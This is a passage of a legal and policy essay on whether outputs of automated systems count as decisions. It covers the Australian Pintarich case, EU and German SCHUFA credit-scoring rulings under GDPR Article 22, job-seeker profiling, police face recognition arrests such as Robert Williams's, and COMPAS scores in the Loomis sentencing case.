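Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich about the natural meaning of the letter but ruled against him. In their view, a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He hadn't intended to include the sentence about it, and he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The judges accepted that people might see the result as unfair, but thought such situations were unlikely to arise often.

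Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. Nobody would deny that this person had sent a decision. Kerr also thought that the expectation of a human mental process was becoming outdated as agencies automated their work, and he doubted that cases like this one would stay rare. He was also concerned about the bank, which had lent money on the strength of the letter.

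In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018). According to the journal article *‘It is a bad look’*, a senior tax officer used those words to describe the office's refusal to waive the interest.

Kerr has the stronger argument about reliance. A taxpayer can read a letter but can't find out what the officer was thinking, so under the majority's test the office may be able to disown a letter months after someone has borrowed money because of it. The officer was also what Baum and Laux call a gate, because no letter would have gone out without him. A person can therefore be a necessary part of the process without deciding anything.

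In a fully automatic system, nobody reaches a conclusion about any individual, so under this test there would be no valid decision. That might help someone who contests an automatic debt, but it might also leave someone who relied on an automatic approval with nothing. Parliament can avoid both results by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision, and Kerr cited the law on registering business names as an example. The majority didn't address fully automatic systems, and accepted that its description of a decision might not suit every legal question.

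### Australia's unfinished reform

The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* notes that the Royal Commission called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government accepted that recommendation and another for a body to monitor automated decisions. But Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, said in a September 2026 speech that it had implemented neither, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

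Australia's Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on automated decision-making between November 2024 and January 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework for federal agencies (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says the bill would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let people override high-risk ones and give those affected a right to a fast review. The bill would also generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site. The site recorded the bill's progress on the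 day it was introduced, when it hadn't gone beyond its second-reading stage.

Her main example was aged care, where for most of a year an algorithm determined how much support older people received and staff couldn't change results they believed were wrong. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure from the Senate, the government allowed changes, but only to results that were "clearly incorrect". The staff could already recognise errors and lacked only the authority to correct them.

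Some narrower checks already exist or will begin soon. When a bill authorises automated decisions, Senate committees examine whether any involve discretion and whether a system might apply fixed criteria where officials should consider the individual case, according to drafting guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025). From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the federal privacy law must include key details of their automated decision-making in their privacy policies (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Automated Decision Making*, 2025). People will be able to learn from these policies that a system exists, but the requirement won't give them anyone to appeal to.

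The Australian government planned to bring back some of its most severe automated welfare penalties in late October 2026. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of faulty software and failures to apply social security policy correctly. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports that the employment department promised to make the necessary software changes and give staff better guidance and training. Welfare advocates objected that the government hadn't shown how it had dealt with the earlier unlawful decisions.

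## Credit scores in Europe: when a score counts as the decision

In the Australian tax case, two judges held that a letter contained no decision because the officer who sent it hadn't reached one. European credit scoring cases raise the opposite problem, where a company scores someone but denies having decided anything. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such a score can itself be the decision, even if another company then refuses the loan.

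### What Article 22 requires

The ruling interprets Article 22 of the GDPR, which the European Commission has since proposed to amend and the UK has replaced in its own law. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for a person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", though its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

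Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or she has explicitly consented. Even then, she must be able to give her point of view, contest the result and have a human intervene. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

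Before the ruling, lenders generally thought they could avoid all this by having a person take the last step, according to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*.

### One company scores, another refuses

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores to lenders and shops. Each score estimates how likely a person is to pay, and SCHUFA calculates it by comparing that person with groups of people who had similar records in the past.

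A woman known in the case as OQ contacted SCHUFA after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent and described its method in broad terms. It wouldn't disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets, and it said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

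The EU court held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The court found that the score also met the third condition, a significant effect on the applicant, because it played a determining role. For this it relied on a finding by the Wiesbaden judges that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The court concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

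The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because banks generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. The applicant would have a right to an explanation that nobody had to provide, which the court called a gap in legal protection. Companies could also get around Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another act on it.

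This is a strong argument for making SCHUFA explain its scores, but treating the score as the decision is a less convincing way to give the applicant a human hearing. A SCHUFA employee can correct a wrong entry, but the loan is up to the bank, whose employees can't explain the score. The court left open whether the bank's refusal might be an automated decision too.

According to Noguera, a bank employee made the final decision in the case. That employee was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because there would have been no refusal without the employee. But the EU court's test depends on how much the score influenced the result, so Article 22 can apply even when the result required a person.

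Credit scores could still be lawful after the ruling if one of the exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether a section of Germany's data protection act authorised them. It doubted this because the section regulated only the use of scores, not their calculation. A new section on scoring, set out in the parliamentary paper *Drucksache 209/26* (2026), replaced it on 20 November 2026.

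### Three lenders and one score

Nathan Genicot points out an odd consequence in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023): the same score could be a decision for one lender but not for another, depending on how each uses it.

Suppose an agency sends low scores to three lenders. A mail-order shop refuses 98 per cent of its low-scoring applicants, a high-street bank 60 per cent and a credit union 10 per cent. The agency does the same work for all three. The shop's refusal rate closely matches the court's "almost all cases", so the agency probably made decisions about the shop's applicants, but probably not about the credit union's. The bank's case is unclear because the court gave no threshold.

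The refusal rate is also imperfect evidence of how much a lender relies on the score. Suppose the bank refuses 20 per cent of applicants with good scores. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the score would account for 40 of the 60 refusals among every 100 low scorers. But low scorers probably also have lower incomes and more debt, which the bank can see on their application forms, so the score probably accounts for fewer than 40. The shop's staff might even study every application and independently decide to refuse 98 per cent of low scorers, although few shops would pay for that.

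The credit union raises a different difficulty, because whether its score counts as a decision can depend on whether we look at its usual practice or at a single refusal. Perhaps it normally considers the whole application but refuses automatically, based on the score, when someone applies at night. For an applicant it turned down at midnight, the score was as decisive as it was for any of the shop's customers.

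An agency may also have to tell people about automated decisions before it knows who will buy their scores. Genicot credits this point to Binns and Veale, who wrote the 2021 article on multi-stage decisions introduced in the first section. Employers and insurers buy credit scores, as do lenders.

### Proving that the score mattered

Binns and Veale had also asked whether a decision must actually affect someone to count as significant, or whether a potential effect is enough. Austrian and German courts had to answer that question once people began asking credit agencies to explain their scores.

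In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. Such companies check scores before letting customers pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. The lower court thought this possibility was enough to entitle him to an explanation. The credit agency objected that it might then have to give an explanation merely because it had "somehow, somewhere, at some time perhaps" contributed to an automated decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed with the agency and set the ruling aside, because the lower court hadn't established that anyone had made a specific decision about him.

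This is difficult for applicants, who can't see how the lender makes its decisions. In July 2025 a Munich appeal court was similarly strict with a claimant who wanted to stop SCHUFA-style automated scoring. It held that the claim fails unless the claimant shows that a decision rested decisively on the score (OLG München, 2025).

Germany's Federal Court of Justice lowered that hurdle on 21 October 2026, in four cases about letters SCHUFA had sent in 2023. SCHUFA won its appeals against a Dresden appeal court's order to explain more, and the Dresden judges must now examine each score separately to see whether it decided anything (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). But the federal judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

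A claimant now has to show only that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards. According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the courts will then presume that the score was decisive. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares the score to lightning and the refusal that follows to thunder.

Applying the presumption to the three invented lenders means looking at each individual refusal rather than at the lender's usual practice. Every refusal in the table is assumed to have come soon after the score.

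| Lender | Refusals among 1,000 low scorers | Would usual practice make the score a decision? | Applicants who could use the German presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-order shop | 980 | Very probably | 980 |
| High-street bank | 600 | Unclear | 600 |
| Credit union | 100 | Probably not | 100 |

The presumption will sometimes be wrong. A lender may refuse an applicant because of her income, even though it has just received her score. The lender's records could show this, but SCHUFA, which has to answer the claim, doesn't hold them and would have to ask the lender for them. That seems a fair burden for a company that sells scores to lenders, and it is lighter than the burden on an applicant who has no business relationship with SCHUFA and no access to the lender's files.

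The presumption doesn't help the other 900 applicants, whom the credit union accepted, or someone who wants to understand her score before applying for a mortgage. Hubrig objects that people can now examine the calculation only after it has harmed them, which turns a right of access into a way of limiting damage. The federal judges also questioned whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

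Hubrig is right that it would be better to find a mistake before someone loses a home because of it. However, the limitation comes largely from the GDPR, which requires the additional explanation only for automated decisions. People can still see the data and scores an agency holds about them, as the four claimants did in 2023. SCHUFA has also introduced a new score with twelve published criteria, though Hubrig doubts it is as transparent as SCHUFA suggests.

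### What the agency has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU court ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg GDPR judgments from EU courts in 2025*, the company responsible for the automated decision must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.

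The court suggested that an agency might explain a score by telling the person how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had missed one payment instead of three. Giving her the formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it, and a long description of every step isn't enough either. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

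German courts have since applied this to SCHUFA. When OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, the court held that SCHUFA had failed to explain the factors and weights behind her score of 85.96 per cent, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The Federal Court of Justice agreed that an agency can't refuse to explain a score merely by calling its method a secret. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of someone's credit history, and how it weighed the ratings against one another. The Dresden court will decide how detailed the explanation must be. A regional court in Bavaria, LG Bayreuth (2025), held that people may claim damages if opaque automated processing leaves them feeling powerless.

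Even a perfect explanation of the score may not fully explain the refusal. If OQ learned exactly why she scored 85.96 per cent, she still wouldn't know whether the bank's cut-off was 86 or 95. The EU court gave her access to SCHUFA, which understood the score, but the bank decided how to use it, and SCHUFA may not know the cut-off either.

An authority can also go further than requiring an explanation. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports a September 2025 case in Austria, in which a consumer had applied online to an energy supplier. The data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on his scores for use in automated decisions unless he consented. But Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that people who refuse consent to credit scoring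 would probably be worse off, in which case those who agree haven't consented freely.

### Job seekers in Austria and Poland

SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, but a public office can also divide a decision between its software and its staff. Austria's employment service, the AMS, developed a tool that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into high, medium and low groups. The group was meant to help determine what support each person received, and a counsellor had the final say.

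In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the tool, partly because it feared that counsellors would routinely accept the result. A lower court lifted the ban because it found that counsellors made the decisions. Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) overturned that judgment. It held that profiling is itself an automated decision if the result strongly guides what someone else does and significantly affects the person profiled. The lower court therefore had to examine how counsellors would use the groups, and their formal right to depart from them was not enough to show that they made the decisions.

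From 2014, job centres in Poland asked unemployed people a set of questions, and software used the answers to assign each person one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help available. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases.

The clerks agreed with the software 99.42 per cent of the time. It's hard to believe that a short questionnaire was accurate enough about something as complicated as a person's prospects for careful clerks to agree that often. The reasons clerks gave for accepting the profiles also included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. But a clerk who disagreed could presumably have entered an answer differently, which the override figure wouldn't include.

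Under the SCHUFA test, the Polish profiles look much like decisions, since the software's result stood in nearly every case and restricted what help people could get. No court ruled on that question. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because parliament had not specified in a statute which personal data the job centres could use, and the government abandoned the scheme the following year.

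### Symbolic review at Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more directly at what human reviewers do. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud, so they lost their work. Uber said its employees had reviewed the evidence before acting. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the appeal court held that Uber hadn't shown that its employees' role was much more than a "purely symbolic act".

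In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also applied the rules on automated decisions to fraud scores and earnings profiles that influenced which trips each driver got. A single trip matters much less than a dismissal, but a driver who regularly gets worse trips may lose a lot of income without ever receiving a refusal she could contest.

The Amsterdam court asked how much the human had contributed, whereas the EU court asked how much the lender relied on the score. The two questions usually have the same answer, because a reviewer who does nothing leaves the software to determine the result. But the answers can differ when the software is very accurate. Suppose an employee spends an hour on each fraud alert, interviews the driver and agrees with the software 98 times in 100. Her review is more than symbolic, yet the software's alerts lead to dismissal "in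 almost all cases". It would be odd to treat the alert as the decision, so "draws strongly" should mean that someone relied on the output, not just agreed with it.

### Is the test too vague?

Boardman and Lölfing, two lawyers who advise companies on data protection, think the EU court's test is hard to apply and that some regulators have read too much into it. In their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders to consider factors besides the score, so they call the court's assumption that lenders rely heavily on the score a "questionable premise". They also object to extending the ruling to AI tools in general, since many of these supply only one of several factors in a decision.

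The contracts are weak evidence of what lenders do, because a lender can promise to consider other factors and still refuse everyone below a cut-off. But the EU court took the Wiesbaden court's finding about lenders' practice as given, and another court could hear evidence about a different lender and find the opposite.

Another problem is that an agency may be bound by the prohibition on automated decisions because of how its customers behave. If the mail-order shop ignores its contract and refuses nearly every low scorer, the agency has made automated decisions, perhaps without knowing it. The shop could also try to escape the test by accepting low scorers at random. Approving 100 of the 980 people it now refuses would lower its refusal rate from 98 to 88 per cent without anyone assessing an applicant more carefully.

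A clearer rule would also have drawbacks. If any human involvement exempted a decision from Article 22, the shop could avoid the article by paying someone to click "refuse". Genicot considers the opposite rule, under which every credit score would count as a decision. Agencies would know how the law treated their scores, but the credit union's careful use of scores would fall under the same prohibition as the shop's automatic refusals.

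Genicot also mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a person's score for a reasonable fee, along with the main factors that lowered it, however anyone uses the score. A similar rule in Europe would close most of the gap that worried the EU court without settling who made the decision. It would also answer Hubrig's complaint, because people could ask for their score before a lender turned them down. But it wouldn't require anyone to reconsider a rejected application, so a court would still have to work out whether the bank's employee had really considered it.

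In 2021, Binns and Veale doubted that courts could interpret Article 22 clearly, fairly and consistently for many realistic processes. The rulings since then have made it harder to avoid the law by adding a token human step. However, a credit agency now cannot tell when it calculates a score whether that score counts as a decision.

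## Face recognition matches that police may use only as leads

Many American police departments try to limit in advance how heavily officers rely on a face recognition match, whereas courts have to work out afterwards how heavily a lender relied on a credit score. The departments' policies let officers treat a match only as an investigative lead and require other evidence before an arrest.

### A ranked list of similar faces

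A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which the civil rights group filed in a Detroit case, software converts the face into a numerical code. It compares this code with codes made from photographs of known people, such as arrest or driving licence photographs, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then lists the most similar faces in order. The culprit may be anywhere on the list or not on it at all.

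A large database will usually contain people who look like the culprit. Suppose the software rates two different people as a close match once in 100,000 comparisons. A false match is very unlikely if police compare the culprit's picture with one neighbour's, but they can expect two or three false matches if they search the St Louis area's database of more than 250,000 mug shots. If the culprit has no photograph in the database, everyone the search returns is innocent.

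Real searches may do worse. The Washington Post investigation *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that the software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs. But nobody has independently tested it the way police usually use it, with blurry stills and an officer choosing from the list. The St Louis policy warns officers that the results are "nonscientific" and shouldn't be the sole basis for any decision.

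### How Detroit police came to arrest Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing five watches from a shop. He spent about 30 hours in jail for a theft he hadn't committed. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which his lawyers filed against the city, describes the investigation step by step. It gives only his side, and the city later settled without admitting liability.

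A security camera had filmed the thief in October 2018, from above and in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. Five months later, at a detective's request, the Michigan State Police ran a face recognition search on a still from the video. The software matched the still to Williams's expired driving licence photograph, but didn't rate his current one as a likely match. That should have made the investigators cautious, since both photographs showed the same man.

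An analyst, Jennifer Coulson, picked Williams out of hundreds of faces that the software had returned. The Washington Post quotes her later testimony: "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips". Coulson used her own judgment and could have rejected every face, but the software had already selected those faces for their resemblance to the thief, so it isn't surprising that she found one convincing. The report sent to Detroit left out the other candidates and Williams's similarity score, and warned in capitals that the match was not probable cause to arrest.

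Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. A sales assistant had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Bussa couldn't get the shop's employees to take part in a line-up. Instead, he arranged for a security consultant who had seen the thief only on video to look at six photographs, including Williams's. Another detective had told her that face recognition had already found a match. She compared the photographs with a still she had brought along, in effect repeating the analyst's comparison.

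Bussa requested a warrant the same day. He described the match as a "hit" and didn't mention that the consultant wasn't an eyewitness. A sergeant who worked in timekeeping approved the request, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate issued the warrant. Neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video, so they could judge the evidence only from Bussa's description.

All the evidence against Williams came from the same poor video. Bussa believed that the thief had also stolen from other shops, but the number plate police had from those thefts had no connection to Williams. Nobody checked where Williams had been at the time, when he was driving home from work, outside Detroit.

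### Why a witness tends to pick the same person

A line-up can be good evidence when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his face, such as owning the getaway car. If he is innocent, he probably doesn't look much like the culprit, so a witness has little reason to choose him over the other five people. But if police found him by searching for faces like the culprit's, he may be the only person in the line-up who looks like the culprit, even if he is innocent. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told The Washington Post.

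Suppose police think a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and then get one more piece of evidence. How much that evidence should change their minds depends on how often they would get it against an innocent suspect. The percentages here are invented.

| New evidence | Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness picks a suspect whom police found through his car | 80% | 10% | 89% |
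| Witness picks a suspect whom police found through his face | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| Phone records place a suspect found through his face at the shop | 80% | 1% | 99% |

The witness may be equally honest and careful in the first two rows. In the second, her choice adds almost no evidence, because she would probably have chosen an innocent look-alike too. Phone records are much more useful because a person's resemblance to the thief doesn't affect where their phone was.

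The same reasoning applies to a second examiner who looks at the same two photographs. Detroit nevertheless responded to Williams's arrest partly by adding approvals. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police department says it created a face recognition policy with "three independent sign offs".

Porcha Woodruff's arrest in February 2023 shows that several approvals may not prevent a mistaken arrest. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a search for a woman involved in a carjacking produced 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, an analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The victim, who had spent hours with the woman, then picked an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff from a line-up. A captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate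 approved the warrant.

The officer in charge, LaShauntia Oliver, realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video plainly wasn't. By then Oliver couldn't cancel the warrant herself. She told her superior and a magistrate that they had the wrong person, but the charges remained for almost three weeks.

Woodruff sued Oliver, arguing that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. In August 2025 the judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed the case, partly because Woodruff had cited no law requiring Oliver to investigate further. The judge didn't decide whether the match had tainted the line-up. The ACLU had made that argument, but Woodruff had declined to adopt it.

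### Evidence that doesn't depend on the face

Williams's case ended in June 2024 with a payment of $300,000 and new rules for the Detroit police. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the agreement, which the court can enforce for four years. Several of the new rules would have stopped the investigation of Williams.

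| Rule in the settlement | What happened to Williams |
|---|---|
| Police may search only for suspects in violent crimes or first-degree home invasions | The crime was shoplifting |
| The examiner must disclose the age of the matching photograph and how many others of that person the database holds | Bussa didn't tell the magistrate that the match was to an expired licence |
| Police need a reliable reason apart from the match to put someone in a line-up | The match was the only reason |
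| Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up | The consultant had seen only the video |
| The officer showing the photographs must not know who the suspect is | Bussa knew, and stood nearby |
| Police may not make an arrest on a match and a line-up alone | They had nothing else |

The settlement also requires more approvals, including written permission from two commanding officers before an arrest, but the requirement for other evidence matters more. Under the new policy, officers must establish probable cause by methods other than face recognition, such as phone data or DNA. Read strictly, this means the other evidence must establish probable cause without the match. An officer couldn't meet that standard by adding that the suspect lives nearby, which may be true of thousands of people.

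Other evidence can also reveal mistakes that have nothing to do with the software. In July 2024, Miami police jailed Jason Vernau for three days over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. Face recognition had correctly identified him in a bank's video, but the bank had sent the police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a genuine cheque for $1,500. Even a flawless examiner would have approved the match, but the time of the transaction would have shown that he was the wrong man.

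If police must have other evidence, they will sometimes be unable to act on a correct match. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested four people after matches that they hadn't independently corroborated, and one pleaded guilty to theft. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, told the Washington Post that officers must be allowed to use common sense. But common sense is a poor safeguard if it means looking at the two faces again, because people are bad at telling unfamiliar look-alikes apart.

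In the settlement, Detroit also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

### Departments that arrest without other evidence

The Washington Post found 75 police departments that use face recognition, and 40 shared records of cases that led to arrests. Only 23 of these had records detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated their matches. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence, mostly in breach of their own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Most of the 75 departments shared no usable records, so the findings don't establish how common the practice is nationally, but they show that a written policy often isn't enough to prevent it.

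Police can also disregard a witness who picks someone other than the software's match. In 2021, officers investigating an assault near St Louis showed a photo line-up to the victim, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing of the attack. He set aside the photograph of Christopher Gatlin, whom face recognition had suggested, and pointed to another man. The officers kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin, who spent 16 months in jail. In 2024, a judge watched the recording of the line-up and excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

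ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes one wrongful arrest and lists at least thirteen others that are publicly known. Seven of the eight people in the Washington Post's earlier count were Black, and federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. There may be many more wrongful arrests, since police seldom disclose that they used the technology, according to The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024).

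New cases continue to reach the courts. US Marshals arrested a Tennessee grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025, and she spent six months in jail. She is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. In Florida, a man named Dillon says the police left evidence they had in his favour out of their warrant application. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), number-plate records indicated that his vehicles weren't in the county around the time of the crime. If that is true, a rule requiring officers to look for other evidence wouldn't have been enough unless it also required them to disclose what they found.

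In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar claim proceed against a detective in Florence, the town where police had made the four uncorroborated arrests. Prosecutors had dropped cheque fraud charges against Alain Vizcay Osorio after he showed he wasn't in the bank at the time. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge refused the detective immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court hasn't yet decided what he did.

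This ruling concerns arrests based on a match alone. It doesn't clearly cover arrests where police add a line-up to the match, the question Woodruff's case left open. Detroit's settlement covers those arrests, but it applies only to Detroit.

In a Cleveland murder case, a judge applied a similar principle to a search. The judge excluded evidence that police had found with a search warrant, accepting the defence's argument that a match was like a tip from an anonymous informant. Prosecutors appealed, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert*. If other courts take this approach, police will need evidence independent of the match before they search a suspect's home.

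### Immigration officers and the "definitive" match

US immigration officers reportedly follow almost the opposite rule. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can scan someone's face with a phone app called Mobile Fortify to look up the person's identity and immigration status. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE officials described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to his account in Common Dreams, they also said an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate.

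This is Thompson's report of what the officials said, which is weaker evidence than a published ICE policy. The ACLU of Maine condemns the practice but adds "if true". The *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC and its allies, says that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that developed the app, doesn't treat face recognition as definitive. When there is a problem with a match, CBP checks federal identity documents.

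The app's accuracy is also in dispute. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's testimony that the app gave two different names for one detained woman, both wrong. An officer couldn't have treated both results as conclusive.

A birth certificate has no photograph, so an officer may reasonably doubt that it belongs to the person carrying it. That doubt is a reason to check further, perhaps against a passport. Detroit's rule lets other evidence override a match, but the rule Thompson describes does the reverse. An officer would still have to detain the person, so would still be a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but could disregard anything the person said or produced.

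CBP has also released an app called Mobile Identify for local police who help enforce immigration law. After an officer scans a face, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let the person go, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. A Detroit detective, by contrast, receives a possible name and a warning to investigate further.

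## Risk scores that advise judges

A judge probably has more freedom to reject an algorithm's recommendation than anyone else who receives one. She has her own file to read and doesn't need a manager's approval to disagree. Judges in many American courts receive a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. They use these scores mainly shortly after an arrest, to decide whether the defendant can go home until trial and whether he must first deposit money (cash bail), and after a conviction, to choose a sentence.

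### What goes into a score and what the judge sees

Dozens of American jurisdictions use a pretrial tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses a defendant's age and eight details of his criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, but not his race or gender. A formula turns these nine facts into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. Each jurisdiction then applies its own rules to turn these scores into a recommendation. According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives the scores, the nine facts, the events behind them and the recommendation.

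COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The judge sees a chart with three bars that rate pretrial risk, the risk of reoffending in general and the risk of violent reoffending on a scale of one to ten. The company treats the weight it gives each factor as a trade secret.

In their review of the research in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that most of these tools use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. They cite an earlier review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, which found that the tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. If you pick at random one defendant who went on to offend and one who didn't, a tool in this range will give the first a higher risk score roughly 64 to 73 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing.

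A score is based on how people with similar records behaved, so it can be odd for an individual. Wisconsin's corrections department tells its staff that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if he has never committed a violent offence.

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing had a COMPAS chart that showed him as high risk on all three bars. The report also included a warning that the scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

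Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the score had violated his right to due process because its method was secret, so he couldn't check its accuracy, because it judged him by the behaviour of a group, and because it took his gender into account.

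In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments without dissent. The justices said that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his COMPAS report and argue that the score was wrong. They thought a score could help a judge tailor a sentence to the defendant if she weighed it with other information. They also accepted that including gender made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that Horne had relied on gender.

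The court did limit how judges may use a score. They may consider it, but they may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also can't be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence, and any report containing a COMPAS score must warn her that:

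- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and it needs regular updating;
- its makers designed it for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

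### Could a judge comply, and would anyone know?

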